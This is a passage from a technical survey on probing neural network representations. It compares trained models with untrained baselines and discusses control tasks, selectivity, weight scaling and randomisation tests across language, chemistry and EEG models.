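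With all the labels, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind on part of speech and 8 on supertags, and it beat every autoencoder. With 1% of the labels, a few hundred sentences, it scored below the lookup table on both properties and below every autoencoder. The ranking of trained and untrained networks can therefore depend on how many labels the probe is trained on.

Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe memorises configurations of words. Suppose the labelled sentences include "the run", with "run" as a noun, and "they run", with "run" as a verb. If the hidden state of "run" encodes the previous word, the probe can memorise the tag for each pair and reproduce it when the pair recurs. A large treebank contains many of the common pairs, far more than a few hundred sentences do.

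The neighbouring-word experiment described earlier tested this explanation, and every trained LSTM did worse in it than the untrained ones. Neighbouring words were therefore harder to decode from the language models' hidden states, yet those states gave better tags, so memorised configurations cannot explain their lead. The test is less conclusive about the untrained LSTM, because it shows only that the tagging probe could have used the neighbours' identities. The sharp fall with fewer labels makes it more likely that the probe did use them.

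Their probes were multilayer perceptrons with 1,000 hidden units, which are better than linear probes at memorising configurations. If "the" and "run" each add a vector to the hidden state, a linear probe can only add a score for "the" to a score for "run", while a hidden unit in the perceptron can respond to the pair. The untrained LSTM might therefore have been further behind with a linear probe. When Conneau and colleagues tried both kinds of probe on their untrained LSTM, the linear probe scored 7 points lower than the perceptron on sentence length, but at most about 3 points lower on every other task, which suggests that the difference is often modest.

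### Geometric constraints in recent language models

*Decodable but Not Actionable*, the August 2026 study of geometric constraints, covers eight language models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used computer-aided design sketches written as text that lists each element's type, such as line or circle, and its numerical parameters. They removed the constraints that designers had imposed, such as a requirement that two lines stay parallel.

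In the first task, the probe receives the hidden states of two elements and predicts the constraint between them. The eight labels are seven relations, such as parallel, tangent or concentric, and "no constraint". In the second task, the probe receives the average of all the elements' hidden states and predicts how constrained the whole sketch is. A sketch is under-constrained if its elements can still move, well-constrained if the constraints exactly fix them, and over-constrained if it has more constraints than are needed to fix them. The labels for this task come from a simple count of degrees of freedom, which can be wrong when constraints are redundant.

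The table gives the macro-F1 scores, with ranges across the eight models. For the rows on raw numbers, the researchers used no language model.

| Classifier and input | Relation between two elements | Status of the whole sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear, raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Gradient-boosted trees, raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear, untrained model | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
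| Linear, pre-trained model | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Pre-training raised scores on relations roughly four to five times as much as scores on the status of the sketch. The scores of the gradient-boosted trees, a flexible non-linear method, show that the input itself contained useful information about both. For the status of the sketch, random weights were almost enough to make this information available to a linear classifier, raising its score from 0.384 to at least 0.676. This is an example of the random features described earlier. For relations, random weights helped much less, and most of the improvement came from pre-training.

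The order of the elements in the text also helps predict which ones are related. When the researchers shuffled it, the pre-trained models' scores on relations fell by 0.107 to 0.129 but were still 0.059 to 0.100 higher than the untrained models' scores with the original order. This comparison favours the untrained models, because only their input kept the original order. In a second collection of designs, pre-training raised scores on relations by 0.118 to 0.160 in the three models tested. All these gaps were measured with a single random initialisation per model.

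The pre-trained models made little use of this information when prompted for an answer. The researchers gave them a line of text to complete that named two elements, and took the label each model scored highest as its answer. The models' macro-F1 was between 0.028 and 0.344, while probes on the same examples scored 0.683 to 0.725. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's general preference for certain labels raised the range only to 0.142 to 0.380.

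Adding the vector from one label's average hidden state to another's did not reliably change the answers in the intended direction either. But fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to output relations they already represented, or it may have changed the representations.

Probes on the frozen models did almost as well with the same 400 pairs, scoring 0.611 to 0.627, while gradient-boosted trees on the raw numbers reached at most 0.484. With much more data, the trees had come close to 0.70. As in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the benefit of pre-training was clearest when labels were scarce, though the researchers did not probe untrained models with only 400 pairs.

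### A molecule generator and multilingual BERT

Training sometimes adds almost nothing to what a probe can decode. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) probed SynFlowNet, a generative flow network rather than a language model. It builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and learns in training to produce high-reward molecules more often. Here the reward was a standard score of drug-likeness.

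Linear probes predicted drug-likeness with an $R^2$ of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Across all eleven properties, including the presence of halogens, the trained network's advantage was at most 0.036, and the untrained network did slightly better on molecular weight. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, so memorisation did not explain the scores. Without the untrained network for comparison, this control could have made the scores look like evidence that the trained network had learned chemistry. More likely, the probes succeeded because every probed property is a fixed function of the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input.

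Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is close to the opposite case. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) assembled 247 tasks in 42 languages for *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*. Each task concerns one grammatical feature of one class of words, such as the tense of English verbs. In "I read your letter yesterday", the probe has to label "read" as past, which its spelling alone does not reveal. Each task had 2,000 training examples, and no target word appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising the labels of whole words could not help.

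Average probe accuracy was 90.4% for pre-trained mBERT, 73.5% for a copy with random blocks on top of the pre-trained embeddings, and 67.0% for a copy with all its weights randomized. Always choosing the most frequent label gave 41.0%. XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model, scored 91.8% with pre-training and 70.1% without. The main probes had a small hidden layer, but removing it changed the pre-trained models' averages by less than 0.25 points.

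The random copies probably beat the most frequent label because mBERT splits words into pieces. The target words had about three pieces on average, and the probe nearly always read the hidden state of the last one. The same ending can therefore appear in both the training and the test set even when the whole word does not. Acs and colleagues also found that shuffling the words or masking the target's neighbours changed the random models' accuracy by less than one point, so their scores depended almost entirely on the identity of the pieces.

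Still, the 23-point gap does not measure how much of the task requires pre-training. A small LSTM that read the sentences letter by letter and learned only from the 2,000 labelled examples averaged 85.0%, which was 18 points above the random mBERT and about 5 below the pre-trained one. Much of the information was evidently in the spelling, and a network could learn to use it from the probe's own labels, but random transformer weights did not put it in a form the probe could use.

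### Which properties have large gaps

In these experiments, trained and untrained networks mostly differ little on properties that a probe can read from individual tokens, or from counts and averages over them. Random weights preserve this information well. Molecular weight is a sum over atoms, and a probe can usually read the tense of the main verb from the average of the word vectors. Individual words also reveal much of the sentiment of a film review, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sentiment probes did no better, statistically, on BERT than on randomised versions of it.

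The gap between trained and untrained networks is mostly larger when the probed property depends on how tokens combine. In Zhang and Bowman's results, the gap was larger for supertags than for part of speech with every amount of labelled data. In Conneau and colleagues' results, training on translation helped most with the sequence of main phrases, which depends on the structure of the whole sentence.

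The same pattern appears within morphology when pre-trained mBERT is compared with the letter-by-letter LSTM. mBERT beat the LSTM by only 0.7 points on the grammatical number of verbs, which the verb's ending often shows, but by 9.9 points on the case of nouns. In German, for instance, the article usually indicates the case and the noun itself rarely does.

There are exceptions. The lead was also large, at 11.4 points, for the gender of proper nouns. This probably reflects knowledge about particular names, which can come from pre-training but not from 2,000 examples. The lead was small for the status of a geometric sketch, even though determining that status seems to require combining information from many elements.

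Conneau and colleagues found a more puzzling exception when they replaced one noun or verb in a sentence with another and trained a probe to detect the change. Their untrained LSTM scored 73.0% with a linear probe, while the average of the word vectors scored 50.3%, about chance. Training on translation into German lowered the LSTM's score slightly. The researchers suspected a bias in the architecture but could not identify it. The type of property therefore helps predict the gap between trained and untrained networks, but researchers still need to measure it.

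### Why a small gap does not show that nothing was learned

A small gap means that training did little to make one property more accessible to one kind of probe, though the network may have learned a great deal else. A S and colleagues stress that the trained SynFlowNet generates high-reward molecules and the untrained one cannot, even though probes for drug-likeness score almost equally on the two networks. The probes tested only how well the networks represent the properties of a finished molecule, which is a different skill from choosing the next step in building one. There was also hardly any room for improvement on some properties, such as molecular size, for which the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.996.

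Training a probe on many labels can also hide what the network has learned. With all of Zhang and Bowman's labels, probes on the word embeddings alone reached about 90% accuracy on part of speech whether or not the embeddings were trained, because the probes could memorise a tag for each word. With 1% of the labels, the best trained embeddings scored 89.7% and the random ones at most 79.5%. Training had brought the embeddings of similar words closer together, which helps a probe only with words it has seen rarely or never.

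The choice of labels can matter even more, as the Othello experiments show. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves without giving it the board. They used linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The trained network's error rate was at least 20.4% in every layer, only 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the untrained network's. But the trained network had clearly learned a lot about the game, since its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

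When the researchers used a probe with one hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7% in the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% in the untrained network. The gap between the two networks grew from a few points to more than 24. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that a linear probe did even better on the same trained network, reaching 99.6% accuracy with the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar accuracy of 99.4 to 99.5% in the upper layers.

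The size of the gap with these labels is less certain. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34 to 37% for their untrained baseline, but always answering "empty" would have been right about 53% of the time in the 2022 data. A well-fitted probe on the untrained network should therefore probably have scored higher than 37%. The high score on the trained network still shows that the small gap in the first experiment came from the choice of labels.

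Averaging over layers can also hide learning. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used probes to separate text that a model had memorised from other text. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the average effect across layers was 0.323 with pre-training and 0.188 with random weights, so the untrained model reproduced almost three fifths of it. But the untrained model's effect was strongest in the first layer, at 0.327, and had disappeared by the sixth. The pre-trained model's effect peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer and was still 0.241 in the sixth.

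## Choosing and testing the untrained baseline

The gap in probe scores between a trained and an untrained network depends partly on how researchers build the untrained one. They can randomise every weight, only the transformer blocks, or a single block, and they can draw the new weights from a wide or a narrow distribution. These choices also affect which claims the gap supports. The untrained network's score varies with the random seed too, because each seed gives a different network.

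### Four comparisons

| Comparison network | What it keeps from the pre-trained model | What a gap supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and tokenisation | Pre-training as a whole, embeddings included, made the property easier to decode |
| Blocks random | Trained embeddings as well | Training the blocks made the property easier to decode than random blocks do |
| One block reset | All weights outside that block | The score depends on what that block learned, directly or through later blocks |
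| Partly trained checkpoint | All training up to that step | Later training made the property easier to decode |

In Acs and colleagues' results, pre-trained mBERT beat the fully random copy by 23.4 points, of which 6.5 came with the trained embeddings and 16.9 with the trained blocks. Only the 16.9 points are relevant to emergence as Griffiths and Musolesi define it. The split is approximate because developers train embeddings and blocks together, and neither is designed to work with a random version of the other.

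Comparing a trained model with one whose weights are all random does not show how much of the improvement in probe accuracy comes from the trained embeddings and how much from the other layers. In *SAEBench* (2025), for example, linear probes on the language model Pythia-1B scored 94% after pre-training and 84% at step 0, before any training. Some of that 10-point difference may come from the trained embeddings alone.

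*What do you learn from context?* (2019) kept the trained embeddings in a baseline for ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018. The researchers kept the layer that computes a vector for each word from its letters and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. They also probed the word vectors directly, then let the probe combine each word with one or two neighbours on either side. That probe learns from its labels how to use nearby words, so ELMo's lead over it suggests how much longer-range context contributes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reuses the random ELMo and argues that accuracy alone understates how much it differs from the trained one.

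Resetting one block is harder to interpret. A probe at layer 10 may do worse after a researcher resets block 5 because block 5 computed the property, or because blocks 6 to 10 now receive inputs unlike those in training and work badly. Probing the output of block 5 avoids this problem, because no later block is involved and the residual connection still carries what blocks 1 to 4 computed.

If the baseline is a checkpoint from halfway through pre-training and the probe scores the same on it as on the final model, the model may have learned the property in the first half of pre-training.

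*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists another option, a random rotation of the hidden states. This is of no use as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$Ah = (AQ^{\top})(Qh),$$

so a probe on the rotated states can make exactly the same predictions with the weights $AQ^{\top}$. These weights have the same overall size as $A$, so the usual penalty on squared weights makes no difference either. Rotations are useful for testing claims about individual neurons, which they do disrupt.

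### Random encoders over trained word vectors

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) considerably lowered the estimated benefit of training sentence encoders by using a better baseline. It compared random encoders with two well-known trained ones, InferSent (an LSTM trained on natural language inference) and SkipThought (a recurrent network trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences).

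The random encoders all started from GloVe, a set of pre-trained 300-dimensional word vectors. The first multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, for instance by averaging. The second was an untrained LSTM. The third was an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. Wieting and Kiela trained a linear classifier on each encoder for ten tasks, such as sentiment and question type, and averaged the random encoders' results over five seeds.

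On average, InferSent beat the pooled GloVe vectors by 4.7 points, the untrained LSTM by 2.8, and the best random encoder for each task by 1.7. SkipThought was 0.4 points behind the best random encoders, but its older word vectors put it at a disadvantage.

Much of the drop from 4.7 points is due to vector size. The pooled vectors had 300 dimensions, while InferSent and the random encoders had 4,096, which gave the linear classifier more features. On question type, the random projection alone raised accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend a baseline with as many dimensions as the trained encoder.

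*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports that the hidden states of untrained models generally predict reading times and brain scans better as the models get larger. A small untrained model would therefore be too weak a baseline for a large trained one.

Wieting and Kiela also randomised the word vectors, which lowered the random encoders' scores by 5.4 points on average. InferSent would have led an entirely random network by about 7 points, mostly because of its GloVe vectors rather than its trained encoder.

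They also found that the standard software padded some sentences with zeros and included the zeros when it took the maximum in each dimension. In a set of product reviews, this altered the vectors of 59% of the sentences, and 82% of those belonged to one class, so a classifier could use the alteration to help predict the class. The untrained LSTM scored 84.0% on these reviews with the padding error and 78.7% without it. InferSent scored 86.7% with the error, so comparing that score to the baseline's score without the error would have shown a gap of 8.0 points instead of 2.7.

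### A randomisation test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a statistical test for deciding whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that the pre-trained model is no different from a random draw of the baseline. A researcher chooses a test statistic $T$, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and computes its value $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for the pre-trained model. The researcher then generates $B$ random networks, trains a new probe on each, and records the values $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

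$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\{T^{(b)} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where the sum counts the random networks that do at least as well as the pre-trained model. If the null hypothesis is true, the pre-trained model is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ networks. Adding 1 above and below the line counts the model itself as one of them.

Suppose the pre-trained model scores 0.84 and the best of 20 random networks scores 0.80. Then $\hat{p} = 1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 20 had also reached 0.84, $\hat{p}$ would be $2/21 \approx 0.095$. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$. The test is valid for any number $B$ of random networks, but with only one, as in the study of geometric constraints, $\hat{p}$ cannot be lower than 0.5.

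A researcher who tests every layer separately needs more random networks. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to $0.05/12 \approx 0.0042$, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Running a single test, with each network's best score over all layers as the statistic, needs fewer networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three properties, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's hidden states over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the pre-trained model did much better than random guessing at every layer. But their results did not differ significantly from those for the fully randomised networks at any layer, although the difference tended to grow in later layers.

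Logistic regression probes trained on 500 sentences of news text predicted part of speech most accurately from BERT's middle layers. Only in these layers was accuracy significantly higher than in the randomised networks. The effects were also much smaller when measured against those networks than against the most frequent label.

The third property was the latitude and longitude of places, which they predicted from the hidden states of Pythia-160M. For the baseline, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. $R^2$ fell from about 0.45 at the embeddings, as mentioned earlier, to about 0.38 after the last random block. The pre-trained blocks slightly improved the prediction relative to this baseline, and by the final layers the difference was significant at about 25 standard deviations.

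That figure is large because the random networks hardly differed from one another, so it doesn't show that the blocks added a lot of geographical information. Random blocks also made the coordinates harder to decode, so trained blocks could beat them just by doing less damage. If the last layer of the pre-trained model had an $R^2$ of 0.45, it would be 0.07 above the random blocks and no better than the embeddings. Testing whether the blocks improve on the embeddings therefore also requires the embeddings' own score.

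The paper warns that a non-significant result doesn't mean the information is absent. BERT's other layers do contain information about part of speech, but much of it is available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through random blocks. The test measures only what the pre-trained model adds. It may miss a real addition if the random networks vary widely or the probing dataset is small. It can also produce false positives, since up to 5% of untrained networks would pass at the 0.05 threshold.

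### How much random networks vary

Many studies use one random network per model, which can be risky because probe scores can vary with the initialisation. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared two independent random initialisations of each of six networks on three datasets. The networks process EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) rather than language, but the probing method is the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scores of the two initialisations differed by 0.030 on average.

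The largest difference was 0.115, for a network called LaBraM on distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. One random LaBraM scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. The pre-trained LaBraM scored about 0.81, so pre-training would have appeared to lower the score by about 0.05 compared with the first baseline and raise it by about 0.07 compared with the second.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 between two draws corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.027. Averaging over ten random networks would reduce the uncertainty in the baseline to less than 0.01. Many of the gaps in the study are small enough for this to matter. For example, pre-training raised five networks' scores by 0.032 to 0.065 in detecting a brain response to rare events. On sleep stages and on emotions, three of the six networks did at least as well with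 random weights as with pre-trained ones.

Variation between seeds matters less in some comparisons. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares trained and untrained image models by how well they account for brain responses, using four random seeds. Differences between seeds were smaller than the overall gap between trained and untrained models, though they were larger for the older ResNet and VGG designs than for a vision transformer.

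The best layer can also vary between random initializations. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) predicted brain activity from ten untrained copies of GPT2-XL. In one experiment, the best layer was layer 0 for six copies, layer 1 for three and layer 19 for one. The study suggests that two simple features explain the untrained model's success. Sentence length and position in the passage predicted brain activity better without the model's hidden states than with them.

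Picking the best layer by its test score also adds bias. Jeon and colleagues found that it raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case, compared with picking the layer on separate validation data. Even a genuine peak may not come from training. In their own network, an early layer beat the output layer by 0.202 on imagined hand movements, but it did so by 0.183 in the untrained version, so the architecture produced most of the effect.

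### The scale of the random weights

A researcher must also decide how large the random weights should be. Wieting and Kiela tried six initialisation schemes for the untrained LSTM. With five of them, its average over the ten tasks was between 80.8 and 82.3. When they drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average fell to 69.4. InferSent averaged 84.5, so its lead over the untrained LSTM was 2 to 4 points with the first five schemes and about 15 points with the sixth. The random projection's average stayed between 81.5 and 82.1.

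Transformers can be even more sensitive. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, kept the trained embeddings of eight models and redrew their blocks with standard deviations from 0.005 to 1, which gave 156 untrained networks. They followed two quantities through the layers of each network. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average hidden state of one document and that of all the others, and $C$ the covariance of the hidden states within the document. Then

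$$u = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}.$$

A large $u$ means that documents are easy to tell apart, and $d_C$ is the effective number of directions in which tokens of the same document differ.

Most networks with small weights collapsed (large $u$, small $d_C$), so that the tokens of a document became nearly alike. Most networks with large weights turned to noise (small $u$, large $d_C$), and documents became hard to distinguish. In all, 58 networks collapsed, 90 turned to noise, and only 8 ended mostly in the region between, where all eight trained models lay.

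In networks with standard normalisation weights, the switch occurred at a standard deviation between 0.014 and 0.04. The Hugging Face default of 0.02 falls within this narrow range. With that default, different architectures were typically 1.38 orders of magnitude from their common average, compared with 0.085 for the trained models. Two researchers who both use the default may therefore get very different kinds of baseline.

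Song and colleagues measured geometry, not the decodability of linguistic properties, so the effect on a typical probe score is uncertain. A collapsed network would probably be a weak baseline for part of speech, especially if training penalizes large probe weights, because part of speech depends on differences between tokens. A noisy network would probably be a weak baseline for document topic.

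One solution is to match the mean and variance of the trained model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, redrew each weight matrix of several Pythia models from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance. They studied sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many rarely active features, rather than linear probes. On several of their measures, the redrawn networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 networks did. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights.

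The better baseline depends on the claim. To claim that something emerged from pre-training is to compare the trained model with the weights it started from, so the appropriate baseline uses the developers' original initialisation, which may differ from a library's default. Pythia's original starting weights are public. A scale-matched baseline removes the part of the gap that comes from the scale of the weights and leaves the part that depends on their arrangement. If the gap is large with both baselines, the scale of the weights is unlikely to explain it.

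### What to report

A paper should state which weights are random, what distribution they come from, and whether the embeddings are trained, random or updated along with the probe. The phrase "random initialisation" does not specify these details. For example, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) describes its control as the same architecture with random weights and a single seed. It attributes the control's remaining signal to similarity between input embeddings, an explanation that makes most sense if the embeddings were trained.

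The untrained baseline should have the same width, tokenisation, pooling and probing data as the pre-trained model. Researchers should tune the penalty on the probe's weights separately for each network, because a fixed penalty can more than double the gap between them, as the DINOv3 results showed. They should also choose the layer separately for each network, using validation data. If they publish the scores for all layers, readers can check whether a peak in the pre-trained model also appears in the untrained one.

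Readers need the average gap, the number of random networks, and the spread of their scores. Jeon and colleagues add that a paper should explain what changes from one seed to the next. On some of their datasets, each seed also created a new split between training and test subjects, so the spread mixed variation from the random weights with variation from the split. On others, the split was fixed, so the pre-trained model's score could not vary. A p-value is useful but does not replace the size of the gap, as the Pythia result shows.

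When an untrained baseline scores high, probing the embeddings and simple features of the input helps explain why. For text, these features could be word identity, position and sentence length. For EEG, Jeon and colleagues used the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, and a linear probe on these features recognised emotions better than all six pre-trained networks.

None of this requires new pre-training. For 20 random networks, a researcher has to run the probing texts through the model 20 more times and fit 20 more sets of probes. If that takes too much compute for a very large model, three random networks are still better than one. The p-value could not be lower than 0.25, but readers could see whether the gap is much larger than the differences among the three.

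## Controls on the probe itself

An untrained baseline replaces the trained model with an untrained one and keeps the probe. Researchers can also keep the trained model and change the probe's labels, inputs or scoring. These controls mostly check for memorisation, since a probe that has memorised a label for each common word can score well regardless of what the model has learned.

### Building a control task

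A control task uses random labels that a probe can predict only by memorising them. To build one for part of speech, Hewitt and Liang take every word type in a treebank and draw one of the 45 tags for it at random, with the same frequencies as in the real annotation. They then attach that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might become a preposition and "child" an adjective, in every sentence. If $C(v)$ is the tag drawn for word type $v$, the control labels of a sentence are

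$$f_{\mathrm{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \left(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)\right).$$

These labels don't depend on context, and similar words are no more likely than others to share one. Learning the random labels of "dog" and "child" therefore doesn't help a probe predict the label of "cat". The probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and memorise the word's label. Apart from chance matches, its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in its training set.

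Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. It is high if the probe learns the real labels much more easily than arbitrary ones.

Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for syntactic dependencies, where the probe has to find the word each word depends on. The correct answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed random label would not work for sentences of different lengths. Instead, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, the first word, or the last word.

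### How much different probes memorise

Hewitt and Liang trained part-of-speech probes on the first LSTM layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
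| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear probe. The extra capacity raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for that task. Dropout, which is commonly used to prevent overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not help, and the larger probe's selectivity with it was 4.1.

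The two default probes also made different errors. The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often recognised it as part of a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe found separate signs of plurality and of proper names in the hidden state and combined them. If so, the probe did part of the classification itself. But the larger probe was better than the linear one at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

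Linear probes are a sensible default for part of speech, though they still memorise a lot. The choice is harder for dependencies. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% with a selectivity of $-0.7$. The more accurate probe may have extracted syntax that ELMo encodes non-linearly, or it may have learned more of the task on its own.

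### What a gap of 0.3 points can hide

The most useful comparison for questions of emergence is between ELMo and an untrained LSTM that receives ELMo's trained word vectors. The table shows the linear probe's part-of-speech results.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
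| ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On the real tags, the probe on the untrained LSTM is only 0.3 points less accurate than the probe on ELMo's second layer. The random tags show that individual words are much easier to recognise from the untrained LSTM's hidden states. If both probes had relied on word identity alone, the second-layer probe should have done worse on the real tags. It did slightly better, so it probably used other information. Hewitt and Liang attribute its accuracy to "emergent properties of the representation". Training apparently made word identity harder to decode and other information about part of speech easier to decode, with little net effect on accuracy.

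With the larger probe, accuracy was 97.1% on the untrained LSTM and 97.0% on the trained model's second layer, but selectivity was 1.6 and 8.8, respectively. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have found no benefit from training.

This is good evidence that training mattered, but it doesn't measure how much syntax the LSTM layers learned. Of the 10.8-point difference in selectivity, 10.5 points come from the random tags. Training could have produced some of that difference by blurring the distinctions between individual nouns while preserving the broader distinction between nouns and verbs, which the trained word vectors probably already contain. That would still be an effect of training, but a weaker one than learning to work out a word's part of speech from its context.

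### Random labels are easier on some models

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe can learn. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether the score on such a task depends on the probe alone. They ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. Besides two ordinary probes, they tried a method that trains a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text and uses the frozen model to produce the label. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real tags, accuracy on the random tags, and selectivity.

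| Method | Pre-trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 / 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 / 3.1 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 / 69.6 / 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 / 2.2 |
| Trained prefix | 94.3 / 74.5 / 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 / 5.5 |

Every method memorised random tags better on the pre-trained model. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, and they question the assumption that the representation cannot encode random labels.

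Pre-training can give GPT-2 hidden states from which individual words are easy to identify. This helps a probe to memorise any set of labels, including tags that GPT-2 cannot have learned in pre-training because the researchers drew them afterwards. The experiment is therefore a strong objection to treating selectivity as a fixed property of a probe, but a weak one to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relies on control accuracy varying with the representation.

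The effect is the opposite of the one in ELMo, where the probe learned random tags most easily on the untrained network. One likely reason is that the ELMo baseline kept its trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 did not. The linear probe also read the last of GPT-2's twelve layers, and random transformer blocks can make tokens hard to tell apart.

The two controls also give conflicting results for the prefix method. It has the lowest selectivity on the pre-trained model, which suggests that it memorises the most. On the random model, its accuracy is barely higher than that of always choosing the most frequent tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues favour the second interpretation. But the prefix learned three quarters of a set of arbitrary tags on the pre-trained model, so it can learn a task that pre-training did not teach. Its failure on the random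 model shows that it needs a trained model to do so.

### Selectivity in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks across six languages and 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share.

Linear probes for inflection were about 90 to 100% accurate at every layer in most languages, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 out of a maximum of 1. For lemmas, accuracy began at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, and selectivity was close to zero throughout. Li and Subramani infer that models learn general rules for inflection but memorise lexical identity.

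The low selectivity for lemmas is largely due to the task. The English data have 7,848 lemmas and 11,720 word forms, or about 1.5 forms per lemma, so a probe must learn a separate label for almost every word, as it must in the control task. Li and Subramani acknowledge in a footnote that the low selectivity is perhaps unsurprising, given thousands of classes that are often rare. We can therefore infer little from it about whether the models memorised anything.

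The result for inflection shows that the probes relied on more than a separate memory of each word, but not where the regularity came from. English marks most past tenses with "-ed" and most plurals with "-s", and when the tokeniser split a word, the probes read its last piece. An untrained model passes on the identity of that piece, as the random copies of multilingual BERT did, so probes trained on it could also have positive selectivity. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Li and Subramani describe inflection as linearly decodable throughout the model, which the probe scores support directly.

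### Counting the effort a probe needs

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe performs, but not how many training examples it needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measures both by treating the labels as a message. The sender has the hidden states and the labels, and the receiver has only the hidden states. If they share a probe that gives a label the probability $p$, the sender can transmit that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a better probe makes the message shorter.

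The receiver does not start with a trained probe, so both sides have to learn one as the labels arrive. In the online code, the sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both sides train identical probes on these labels and use them to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. With $m$ blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total length is

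$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

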